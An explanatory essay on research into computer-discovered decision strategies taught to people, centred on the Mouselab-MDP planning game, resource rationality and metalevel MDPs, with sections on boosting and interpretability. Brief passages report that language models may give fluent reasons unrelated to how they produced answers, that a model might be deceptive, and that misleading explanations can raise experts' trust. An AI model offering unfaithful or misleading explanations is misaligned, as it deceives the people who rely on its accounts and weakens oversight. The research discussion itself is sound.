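# Using AI to discover decision strategies and teach them to people

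## From hand-made decision rules to strategies found by machines

Computers can now find good strategies for many kinds of decisions, including strategies that people miss. Researchers working across psychology and computer science are trying to put those strategies into a form that people can learn and use for themselves. In this work, a strategy is a rule for what to look at, what to think about next, and when to stop and decide.

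Much of the research uses one planning game. A player moves a spider across a web in three steps, from the centre to an outer corner, and wins or loses money at each place the spider lands on. The amounts are hidden at first, but the player can pay a small fee to uncover any of them before moving. In the most studied version, the outermost places hold far larger gains and losses than the places on the way. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, computed the best strategy for this version, which is to check the possible final destinations first and, on finding the top prize, to go straight there without uncovering the amounts in between.

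Many people start differently. In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) traced how players' strategies changed from round to round. At first, the most common kinds were to look at very little or to look first at the places nearest the spider. With practice, many players switched to looking first at the far end, but far from all of them did so reliably. In the experiment by Callaway and colleagues, people who had practised without feedback clicked on a final destination first in 66.1% of the test rounds. Teaching the better strategy looks worthwhile because it is easy to follow once someone has pointed it out.

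### Older ways of improving decisions

Paying people to decide well, or urging them to, does little if they lack a good strategy. Educators have therefore often taught the principles of logic, probability and expected utility theory. Under expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. According to *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022), the main weakness of this approach is the mental effort it demands on any realistic problem. The approach is difficult even in the spider game, where every route has an expected value of zero before the first click because gains and losses are equally likely everywhere. To choose a click by calculation, the player would have to work out what each click might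 reveal, which further clicks each result would justify, and what all of them would cost.

Practice is the other traditional way to learn a decision strategy. It works when feedback is reliable, valid and prompt, and Callaway and colleagues list financial investment, college admissions and the diagnosis of mental disorders as fields where feedback often lacks these qualities. Even in a laboratory, practice can be slow. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder (2024) built a version of the game with a best strategy that nobody was likely to know beforehand. Exactly one of the three branches began with a gain, and the two end points of that branch always held +50 and −50. The game deducted 30 points for looking at an end point and 1 point for looking at a place next to the start. The best strategy was to look at the nearest places until it was clear which branch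 began with the gain, and then to look at one of that branch's end points. That one look showed which end point held +50, and the player should go there.

Of the 349 people whose play He and Lieder analysed, 0.79% used this strategy on the first round and 28.57% on the last, after 120 rounds with a cash bonus at stake. The task was deliberately strange, and the instructions did not give the size of the fees, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast people learn ordinary tasks. Still, most people were not using the best strategy even after long practice.

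A third approach is to teach heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the available information. Psychologists have long disagreed about how good these are. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) trace one tradition to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who saw heuristics as economical and usually effective but also as the source of predictable errors. A later tradition, associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, holds that a heuristic can do as well as a more laborious method, or better, when it fits the environment. The dispute matters for teaching because it makes sense to look for better shortcuts and pass them on if shortcuts can be good, but to design choices around them if they are mostly faults. Hafenbrädl, Waeger and colleagues (2016), in *Applied Decision Making With Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics*, apply the second view to aviation, medicine and finance, where people often cannot know or calculate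 all the risks.

Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, describe a hand-made rule of this kind for spotting banks that are likely to fail. David Aikman and colleagues built it from statistical analysis and the knowledge of experts at the Bank of England. It is a tree of at most four yes-or-no questions. If a bank's leverage ratio, roughly its capital as a share of its balance sheet, is below 4.1%, the bank gets a red flag at once. Otherwise the user answers a second question about another measure of capital. The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, which is similar to the performance of a more complex statistical model. It also raised false alarms for half of the banks that survived.

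In another example, trainers told the owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move money between the drawers only with a written IOU. Herzog and Hertwig report that training in such rules had a substantially greater effect than conventional accounting lessons.

Hand-made rules can work well, but there are few of them and they spread slowly. Callaway and colleagues call these the two bottlenecks of the approach. Someone first has to find a simple rule that reliably leads to good decisions, which takes time and can go wrong. Then someone has to teach the rule to many people, with good feedback for each. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) point out in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* that both the search for strategies and the design of training and flowcharts historically relied on human expertise alone.

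Newer research uses computers both to find decision strategies and to teach them. One program searches for the strategy with the best results after accounting for the time and mental effort it takes, a standard known as resource rationality. Other programs teach the strategy, either through flowcharts generated by an algorithm or through practice with automatic feedback. This helps only if the strategy works better than what people already do, and if people can carry it out and keep using it in situations they weren't trained for.

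### Boosting, nudging and handing over the decision

Psychologists call this kind of help boosting. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define boosts as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. They contrast them with nudges, which change the setting of a choice so that people tend to choose a certain way but remain free to do otherwise. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is a typical nudge. It raises enrolment because many people keep the default, and they don't need to learn anything about saving. A boost could instead teach them the rule of 72, by which money that grows at x percent a year doubles in about 72/x years, or about twelve years at 6%.

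When a policy maker takes a nudge away, behaviour should return to what it was, whereas the effect of a successful long-term boost should last. Herzog and Hertwig give an example from Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, who taught people to turn probabilities into counts. Suppose that 10% of the patients who walk into a clinic have sepsis, and that certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of the others. Out of 100 patients, 8 with sepsis and 9 without it will have the symptoms, so the probability that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis is 8/17, or 47%. The training took less than two hours, and three months later people did as well on such problems as they had just after the training.

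Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also recognise short-term boosts, which improve performance only in a specific context. A health authority that prints the counts on a leaflet gives its readers a short-term boost. Both kinds of boost have counterparts in the work on machine-made strategies. A decision aid, such as a flowchart, describes a strategy for people to consult while deciding, and the benefit may well end when they put it away. An intelligent tutor is a program that trains people until they can use the strategy without help. Both kinds of boost require more of people than nudging does, because people need the ability and the motivation to learn.

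Becker and colleagues give two reasons for boosting people instead of letting the computer decide, which would often be simpler. They argue that humans will remain the final decision-makers in areas such as medicine and the courts for ethical reasons, and that many decisions depend on a person's own values. These reasons are good for some decisions but weak for others. For example, one of the tasks they used to test their method was choosing the most affordable mortgage, which a program could do itself if it knew the interest rates.

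The distinction between boosting and nudging also applies to the explanations that people get from AI systems. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that local explanations, which account for a single output, work more like nudges, and that global explanations, which describe how a system behaves in general, work more like boosts. The proposal is theoretical, but it fits decision strategies. Hearing why a program recommends one route gives someone a reason to take it, but they need the general rule to plan the next route alone.

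### Decisions in mathematical form

Before a computer can search for a strategy, someone has to write the decision down in a suitable form, usually a Markov decision process, which models a series of decisions. At each point the decision-maker is in some state and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the immediate reward and the chances of each possible next state. Skirzyński and colleagues write the model as (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T is the transition probabilities, R is the rewards, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the decision-maker reached that state.

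A policy is the mathematical form of a strategy, a function π from states to actions. It gives an action for every state that could arise, or a probability for each available action. The measure of a policy is its expected reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards collected at successive steps. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with the highest expected reward through repeated trial and evaluation. The program tries actions, registers the rewards that follow and shifts towards the actions that did well.

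In the spider game, the moves form a simple process of this kind, with places on the web as states. Choosing what to click is the harder problem, so researchers treat the clicking as a separate decision process. In that process, a state is what the player knows so far, an action is either one more click or the decision to stop clicking, and a policy is a complete planning strategy.

### The Mouselab-MDP game

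The game's full name is Mouselab-MDP, after Markov decision processes and an older research tool, Mouselab. In Mouselab, people chose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden in a table, and clicked on the cells they wanted to see. The clicks showed researchers which information people considered and in what order. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) explains that Mouselab was no use for studying planning because choosing one gamble does not affect later ones.

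Mouselab-MDP adds the missing connection between choices. From the start, the player can go in three directions. Each direction has one place at the first step and one at the second, then forks into two end points, which makes twelve places and six paths of three steps each. Every place holds a hidden gain or loss. Before moving, players can pay $1 per click to reveal as many or as few of these amounts as they like. The score is the sum of the three amounts along the chosen path minus the fees. Some experiments replace the spider with a monkey that climbs a tree, but the layout is the same.

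Skirzyński and colleagues used three reward structures, which differ in how widely the amounts vary at each step. Every amount in a table cell is equally likely.

| Reward structure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | ±$2, ±$4 | ±$4, ±$8 | ±$24, ±$48 |
| Decreasing variance | ±$24, ±$48 | ±$4, ±$8 | ±$2, ±$4 |
| Constant variance | ±$5, ±$10 | ±$5, ±$10 | ±$5, ±$10 |

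With increasing variance, the best strategy starts by checking the end points. A path that ends at +48 is worth at least 48 − 8 − 4 = 36 dollars, and a path that ends at +24 is worth at most 24 + 8 + 4 = 36, so no path with a lower end point can beat one that ends at +48. Another path to a +48 may be worth more, but looking for it costs more than it gains on average. Each end point has a one in four chance of holding +48, so a player who checks them one by one until a +48 appears finds one in about 82% of rounds and makes a little over three clicks per round on average. A player who spends $3 on the three nearest places learns about amounts of $4 at most. Callaway and colleagues compare the structure to the choice between starting a manuscript and watching a video, where the larger consequences come later.

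With decreasing variance, the large amounts lie one step from the start, so a habit of checking the far end first would waste money. With constant variance, the amounts vary equally at every step, but early places have one advantage because each lies on two paths, while each end point lies on only one. The best strategy favours early places, follows up the most promising paths and has a complicated rule for when to stop. Skirzyński and colleagues note that even extensive practice does not bring people close to this strategy.

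The game makes planning visible but sacrifices some realism. People may also plan in their heads without clicking, and the $1 fee is only a stand-in for the effort of thinking. A more serious problem is that the player knows every option and the odds of every amount. Herzog and Hertwig distinguish such "small worlds", where calculating the optimum can be the right standard, from "large worlds", where knowledge is incomplete and a simple heuristic may do better than an optimising model. Most decisions that people want help with are in large worlds. Callaway and colleagues accept that the structure of real problems is only partly known and propose methods that allow for errors in the model.

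### The research groups

Falk Lieder's group did most of the work on planning strategies, first at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and later at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its closest partner is Thomas Griffiths's group at Princeton. The project page, UCLA's *Intelligent Cognitive Tutors*, lists Griffiths and three other Princeton researchers as members. Lieder co-authored the papers led by Callaway, Jain, Becker, Skirzyński and He, so many of the people who developed the game and the theory also designed the training and ran the tests. Replications by independent researchers would greatly strengthen this evidence.

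Two other groups work on different tasks. Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin studies what happens to a machine's strategy when people pass it on to one another.

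## Why make machine strategies understandable to people

Research on making AI systems understandable, a field known as interpretability, mostly serves people who want to check, debug or justify those systems. The work on decision strategies aims instead to help people make better decisions themselves. Skirzyński and colleagues set out to build a method that takes a model of a decision problem and a model of people's mental limits, and returns a good strategy in words or pictures. They count the description as interpretable only if people can use it to carry out the strategy themselves, and they judge it by how much it improves those people's decisions.

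*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists five uses of explanations: learning something for one's own future decisions, checking that the explainer has understood, teaching someone else, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. A flowchart for the spider game is meant for learning, and it could be excellent for that without helping anyone find which part of a program caused a mistake.

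### What counts as success

Explaining a single recommendation may not teach people much. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals, abilities and preferences. They analysed the choices of 628 people, who did five rounds alone, 14 in which most had help from a simulated AI, and five more alone. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the reasons for it. In the last five rounds, they were right 39% of the time, against 32% for people who had never had help, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another group saw the same recommendations but read why the recommended exercise was better than the one a typical person would pick, which addressed a mistake people were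 likely to make again. They were right 47% of the time, significantly more often than either of the other groups.

Being able to predict a model's decisions is also different from being able to make good ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. Observers see a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predict its answer to a slightly different question. This is a good test of what people know about the model, but they can pass it without learning to decide well. For example, if a lending program rejects everyone from a certain postcode, someone who knows this can predict many of its decisions but is no better at telling who will repay a loan.

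Trust is an even poorer measure, because people can come to trust bad advice. When the simulated AI recommended the wrong exercise, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help in the same rounds. Franklin suggests measuring capability by taking the AI away. For example, doctors who have used a program to detect pneumonia in X-rays would do the same work without it two weeks later. If they do as well as they did with the program, and better than they did before they had it, they have learned something. Such tests are far from routine. Franklin cites a review of 241 papers on explanation methods in which 32% had no evaluation.

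### Faithful or useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reaches its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it. Usefulness, meaning that an explanation helps someone decide better, is a third property.

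An exact description of a strategy can be useless to people. In the spider game, each of the twelve places is either still hidden or shows one of four amounts, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible states of knowledge. A table of the program's choice in every state would describe the program perfectly, but nobody could learn it. People can get much more use out of a simpler description, even if it is inexact. Suppose a program always checks the six end points from left to right until it finds a +48. Someone who has learned only to check the end points, in any order, can guess the program's first click only one time in six, but will earn as much as the program on average.

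Skirzyński and colleagues make this trade on purpose. The user of their algorithm limits how complicated a rule may be and chooses α, the share of the original policy's expected reward that the rule must achieve. A rule that describes policy π′ is acceptable when J(π′) ≥ αJ(π), where π is the original policy and J is expected reward. Among acceptable rules, the algorithm looks for one that reproduces as many of the program's recorded steps as possible. If no simple rule fits them all, it leaves out the group of steps that seems hardest to describe and tries again. A learner loses little if the program's rare and peculiar steps are missing from the flowchart, but those steps might be the most important ones for a safety inspector.

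Simplification can also cause trouble when circumstances change. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, with simplified versions of themselves. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of data than on new kinds. On the new data, they sometimes performed worse than the original network and sometimes better. Someone who made decisions with one of the better versions would benefit from its failure to match the original.

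People also change what they learn. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), workers who received a simple tip improved faster, and they gained more by using their own experience to go beyond what the tip literally said. Their final strategy was therefore partly their own, which is good for their work but makes their results harder to interpret as evidence about the program.

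That an explanation helps people is weak evidence that anyone has understood the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. For example, if a method gives the same explanation after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers, that explanation reveals nothing about the model. A rise in players' scores is a poor check by this standard, because an expert who had never seen the program could have written the same flowchart and raised scores just as much. The rise does show that the flowchart contains a good strategy, and if the program was the only source of that strategy, the flowchart probably captures part of what makes the program successful.

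A flowchart based on a program's recorded choices offers at most what philosophers call "functional understanding" of the program. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses the term to mean knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it.

People who have to decide whether to rely on an AI system need explanations that are faithful to how it reaches its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) considers whether this standard is too strict for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, since people's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. It concludes that the standard is not too strict, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. That seems right for an audit, but a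 player who wants to do better at the spider game doesn't need a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

### New words and machines that teach

Some researchers want people both to understand the machine and to learn from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write M for what a machine knows and H for what humans know. They think most interpretability research looks at the overlap, such as familiar chess ideas inside a chess program. They look for M−H, what only the machine knows. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it is concise and helps whoever learns it solve some task. They test a concept by teaching it to another learner, first a program and then a person.

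If machines have ideas that people lack, there may be no words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Researchers who find something in a machine that resembles the human idea of a good answer tend to assume it is the same idea, and a new word would remind them that it may not be. The word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative, which rules out both a full description of the machine's circuitry and a vague summary of its behaviour.

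Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model wrote several answers to each question and scored them itself. The researchers then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, so that it would mean "good" by Gemma's scoring. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma gave those answers an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. This small difference shows only that the model could use the word, since the experiment did not test whether people learned anything from it.

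Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it. To the objection that existing language is enough, since a longer description can always replace a missing word, they reply that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" easily forms "houseboat" and "courthouse". The objection still looks strong for planning strategies, because the best strategy for the spider game with large amounts at the far end fits into one ordinary English sentence. New words would be more helpful for ideas that take a page to describe.

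A later experiment showed why such words need testing on people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a word to produce one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it leads both models to write shorter answers but doesn't mean brevity to people.

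*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which a language model talks with a person, works out what they know and misunderstand, and uses this to teach them to understand the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open up a model and study its parts. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can manage with guidance but not yet alone. In one imagined example, a chess program finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and sets puzzles at that level to introduce an idea that no human has had.

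Critics doubt that such conversations count as a method of interpretation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the result depends on the path the conversation takes, so other researchers will find it hard to reproduce or compare. A language model may also give fluent reasons that have nothing to do with how it produced its answer. Kim and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive, and they accept that models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly.

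These criticisms matter less if the aim is better decisions. A private teacher's pupils can all take the same exam even though their lessons differ. For cases where nobody can look up the machine's concept directly, Kim and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether a chess player's rating goes up. The proposal still needs such experiments, since its examples are hypothetical.

### The case for the programme

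The argument for teaching people strategies that machines have found rests on five premises:

1. Machines hold strategies that people lack.
2. Some of these strategies fit human limits on time, memory and attention.
3. Someone can put them into a teachable form.
4. People then apply them in the right situations without help.
5. This is worth having even where the machine could decide alone.

Each premise can fail even if the ones before it hold. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and new knowledge. A chess program that wins only by examining millions of positions has a strategy that people lack but could not carry out. A player can also learn to check the far end of the web first without learning when that is a mistake.

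Experiments can test the first four premises, and some early results are encouraging. Flowcharts have improved people's planning in the spider game, and four chess grandmasters got better at solving puzzles based on ideas from AlphaZero. The fifth premise is partly about what people should want, so experiments can settle less of it.

### Teaching or delegating

Becker and colleagues argue for teaching people decision strategies because many decisions depend on personal values. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of an investor who scores each option as 0.4 times its returns, minus 0.2 times its charges, minus 0.3 times how long it locks up the money, plus a small bonus if it is linked to the market. The weights reflect what this investor cares about. However, an investor who knows the weights could give them to a program and let it choose. The argument is stronger when people find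 out what they care about only by comparing the options themselves, as they might when choosing a career.

Accountability is a stronger reason to make machine strategies understandable. A doctor or judge who has to answer for a decision should be able to explain it, and "the program recommended it" is a poor explanation. If they can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, their approval does little to protect the patient or defendant.

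Machines may also be unavailable when people need them. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a fixed-asset management system for years. The accountants' loss of skills became apparent only when the system was discontinued. Many everyday decisions are too small or too sudden to be worth describing to a program.

Another reason is that people who can decide well themselves are plausibly better able to notice a machine's mistakes, though the exercise experiment gives this no support. When the AI was wrong, people followed it about 58% of the time, both in the group that learned most and in the group that got ordinary explanations. The test was not quite fair, since people were still learning during those rounds and the wrong recommendations were ones that laypeople tend to choose anyway. But people who learn a strategy from a machine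 may also learn its errors, which would then seem reasonable to them. They need some knowledge from another source to catch those errors.

The most obvious objection is that delegating decisions to AI may give better results. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for people who had its help. Those who learned most from it were right 47% of the time on their own afterwards. Anyone who cared only about the exercise plans should have copied the AI every time. The researchers chose the AI's accuracy, so the gap is not evidence about real systems, but such a gap will widen in any field where machines improve faster than people can learn from them.

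People can reasonably leave a decision to a machine when the goal is clear, the machine is reliable and nobody needs to answer personally for the choice. Teaching the strategy is then mainly worthwhile for people who enjoy the skill or may lose access to the machine. *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) addresses decisions that people are reluctant to leave to machines, such as which project an organisation should fund. Teaching can improve those decisions now, but reluctance alone is a weak argument for keeping them in human hands because it may be mistaken.

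Another objection is that whoever builds the model of the problem chooses what counts as a good decision. Heindrich and Lieder score each project with a weighted sum of its ratings on several criteria. The weights are fixed in advance and determine which questions people learn to ask. An organisation that cares more about its public image than the weights imply would learn to ask the wrong ones. The model's penalty for time spent thinking raises the same problem, since a strategy that is best for someone with an hour to spare is too slow for someone with five minutes.

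Delegating decisions to a machine does not avoid this problem, because someone still has to tell the machine what to aim for. A written rule at least gives people something to inspect, and a program can work out a new strategy for different weights. This argument applies better to flowcharts than to training, because people who have practised a strategy until it feels natural may never learn which weights it came from.

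Finally, teaching can steer people. Franklin warns that persuasive explanations change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, and cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how misleading explanations can raise experts' trust in a system. A lender could, for example, offer a mortgage course that teaches people to compare interest rates but ignore fees. The effects of such a slanted boost might last, as those of successful boosts do.

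Defenders of boosting can answer that it needs the learner's cooperation, and that people can reject a rule they have seen or drop it when it fails. This answer is good for the spider game, where a bad rule costs money within a minute, but much weaker for investments or college admissions, where feedback is slow and unreliable and people have the most to gain from a better strategy. There, someone other than the teacher should test the strategy before people learn it, and should measure the outcomes the learners care about.

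## How a machine finds a strategy suited to human limits

A player of the spider game who uncovers all twelve amounts can always choose the best path, but pays $12 a round to do so. A useful strategy has to lead to good decisions while leaving out most of the looking and thinking.

Resource rationality turns this requirement into a standard that a program can aim for. As *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* explains, the approach takes into account which mental operations people can perform, how long these take and how costly they are. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, calculate the resource rationality of a strategy h in an environment e as

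RR(h, e) = E[R | h, e] − λ · E[N | h, e],

where R is the total reward from carrying out the plan, N is the number of planning steps, λ is the cost of one step, and E stands for the average over many rounds. In the spider game, each click counts as one planning step and λ is $1, so a strategy's resource rationality is simply its average score.

The odds in the increasing-variance version, which has the largest amounts at the far end, give these averages for four simple strategies:

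| Strategy | Winnings per round | Fees per round | Resource rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a path without looking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Look at the three nearest places, then choose | $2.6 | $3.0 | −$0.4 |
| Look at all twelve places, then choose | $45.3 | $12.0 | $33.3 |
| Check end points until a +48 appears, then go to the best one seen | $43.0 | $3.3 | $39.7 |

Checking only end points gives up a little over $2 in winnings but saves almost $9 in fees. Looking at the three nearest places is worse than choosing blindly, because the fees are higher than what the player gains by looking.

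### Deciding how to decide

Comparing a few strategies by hand works only if someone has already thought of the best one. To search through all of them, a program uses the separate decision process that researchers set up for the clicking. A model of this kind, in which the actions are steps of looking or thinking, is called a metalevel Markov decision process, or metalevel MDP. Callaway and colleagues give the model four parts:

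- B is the set of beliefs the player can have. A belief lists, for each place on the web, either the amount the player has seen there or the four amounts it might hold.
- C is the set of computations, meaning the available steps of looking or thinking. In the game these are the twelve clicks, plus the option to stop.
- T is the set of probabilities with which a computation changes one belief into another. A click on a hidden end point leads to one of four new beliefs, each with a probability of one in four.
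- r is the reward. Each click costs $1, and stopping earns the expected value of the path that looks best at that moment.

To find the best policy, the program works out a number Q(b, c) for each belief b and computation c:

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)].

Here b′ is the belief that results from the computation, and the maximum is over all computations c′ that the player could do next. A click's value is its immediate reward of −$1 plus the value of the best continuation, averaged over everything the click might reveal. The best strategy always chooses the computation with the highest Q.

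The value of computation is the difference between Q(b, c) and what the player would get by stopping at once. Consul and colleagues credit the idea to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. It implies that the player should act on what they know as soon as no further step of looking or thinking has a positive value.

### One click at a time

A simplified case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose that a player may click once and must then choose a path. Before the click, every path has an expected value of zero. If the player clicks an end point and finds a loss, they choose another path and still expect zero. If they find +24 or +48, they go there. Each of these gains has a one in four chance, so the click is worth

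(24 + 48)/4 − 1 = $17.

By the same reasoning, a click on a middle place is worth (4 + 8)/4 − 1 = $2, and a click on a place next to the start is worth (2 + 4)/4 − 1 = $0.50.

If the first end point shows +24, another end point can improve the decision only by showing +48, so a second click is worth (48 − 24)/4 − 1 = $5. Once the player has found +48, any one further click is worth −$1, because it costs $1 and cannot change the decision. No end point can beat +48, and the worst possible value at one place on the way there would lower the path's expected value to $40, which is still more than any other known path offers.

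These sums ignore the chance to go on clicking, so the first click looks worth only $17, although the whole strategy earns almost $40. The full calculation by Callaway and colleagues leads to the same advice to check end points and stop at +48. It also covers the rare rounds in which the player has seen all six end points and two or more tie for best. The player should then check the places on the way, working backwards from the end points, until one path is better than the others.

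The Q values also measure how serious a mistake is. A player who first looks at a place next to the start and then plays perfectly loses at most the $1 fee, because they can ignore what they saw. The larger loss comes from looking only at nearby places before choosing.

With constant variance, where every place holds ±5 or ±10, the same one-click calculation gives (5 + 10)/4 − 1 = $2.75 for all twelve places, so it gives no reason to start at one place rather than another. The places differ only once later clicks are counted, because a player who finds a good value at an early place can still choose between the two end points beyond it.

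Deciding when to stop is also harder. Suppose the player finds +10 next to the start and then looks at one of the two end points on that branch. If it shows +10, no single further click is worth its fee. If it shows +5, looking at the other end point is worth 25 cents. The look is worth the same if the first end point shows −5, because it might reveal −10 and save the player from going there. If the first end point shows −10, the look is not worth the fee. The best strategy must also weigh longer series of clicks, so it has no short stopping rule like "stop at +48".

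### Solving larger problems

Callaway and colleagues found the exact solution for the spider game by backward induction, working from the end of the process to its beginning. Once the player has seen all twelve amounts, the only option is to stop, which is worth the value of the best path. The program then evaluates beliefs in which one place is still hidden. It has already calculated the value of each of the four possible outcomes of a click, so it can average them, subtract the fee and compare the result with the value of stopping. It continues with two hidden places, then three, until it reaches the start of the round.

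The number of possible beliefs makes the problem hard to solve. Skirzyński and colleagues put it at 4¹², or over 16 million, the number of ways to fill twelve places with four possible amounts. But a place may also still be hidden, so the full number is 5¹², or about 244 million. Each extra place multiplies that number by five, so a web with 24 places would have about 60 quadrillion. Consul and colleagues report that exact solutions had been limited to problems of three steps. An approximate method had reached six steps, but in a task with only two options at each step and two possible rewards.

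That approximate method was Bayesian Metalevel Policy Search, or BMPS. It does not store a value for every belief. It estimates the value of computation with a formula,

VOC(c, b) ≈ w₁·VOI₁(c, b) + w₂·VPI(b) + w₃·VPIₛ(c, b) − w₄·cost(c).

The first term, VOI₁, is the value of a click, before subtracting its fee, if the player had to choose immediately afterwards. VPI is the value of knowing everything, and VPIₛ is the value of knowing everything about the paths through the place in question. For an end point at the start of the increasing-variance game, VOI₁ is $18 and VPI is $45.3. The true benefit of a click lies between VOI₁ and VPI, so BMPS takes a weighted average of the three terms, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, and higher values allow for the fees of later clicks.

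VPI is the same for every click in a given situation, so it affects whether the player keeps clicking but not where. VPIₛ helps determine where to click. With constant variance, for example, VPIₛ is larger for early places than for end points because two paths run through each early place.

The program now only has to find four good weights. It tries a set of weights, plays simulated rounds with the resulting strategy and uses the scores so far to decide which weights to try next. Because of this shortcut, even the best available formula may miss the best strategy. BMPS is also still slow on large problems, since its running time grows exponentially with the number of places.

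Consul and colleagues reduced the work by copying how people often plan, choosing a goal first and then working out how to reach it. Their hierarchical version of BMPS splits the metalevel MDP in two. One part decides which final destinations to inspect and chooses one based on the destination's own value, and the other plans the path to it. A third component compares the chosen goal with the next best one to decide when to switch from goal-setting to path planning.

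Separating the choice of goal from the planning of the path greatly reduces the number of possible beliefs. For example, a problem might have four destinations, six places on the way to each, and four possible amounts at every place. Each place is either unknown or known to hold one of the four amounts, so treating all 28 places as a single problem allows 5²⁸ beliefs, or about 37 billion billion. When the problem is split, the choice of goal involves 5⁴ = 625 beliefs and the path to each goal involves 5⁶ = 15,625. Consul and colleagues used the method on tasks that require planning up to eight steps ahead and report that its strategies outperformed those of existing planning algorithms.

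The split suits problems in which the value of the final goal matters more than the gains and losses on the way to it, as in most of the problems they used. It would be a poor choice for the spider game with decreasing variance, where the large gains and losses lie next to the start. There, a player who chose a goal for its own value could have to go through a loss of $48 to reach it.

### Unreliable information

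A click in the spider game always shows the true amount, but most information about real decisions is less reliable. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2024) gives the example of choosing a bus when traffic may delay it. In the paper's version of the planning game, each click gives only a rough estimate of the amount, and the player can pay to click on the same place again.

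The player's belief about a place then consists of a best estimate μ and a precision τ, which is higher when the player is more certain. After a reading o with precision τₒ, the new estimate is

μ′ = (τμ + τₒo)/(τ + τₒ),

and the new precision is τ + τₒ. If the player expects 0 and both precisions are 1, a reading of +20 raises the estimate to 10. A second reading of +20 raises it to only 13.3, because the player is already more certain.

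Since players can repeat looks without limit, the number of possible sequences is infinite, which the earlier methods could not handle. Heindrich and colleagues therefore return to the one-click sum. Their method, MGPO, calculates what a look would be worth if the player had to choose a path immediately afterwards. A look can help only by changing which path seems best, either by raising another path above the current best (if the place is off that path) or by dropping the current best below the next best (if the place is on it). MGPO multiplies the chance of such a change by the size of the improvement, subtracts the fee and chooses the look with the highest result. It stops when no look is worth its fee.

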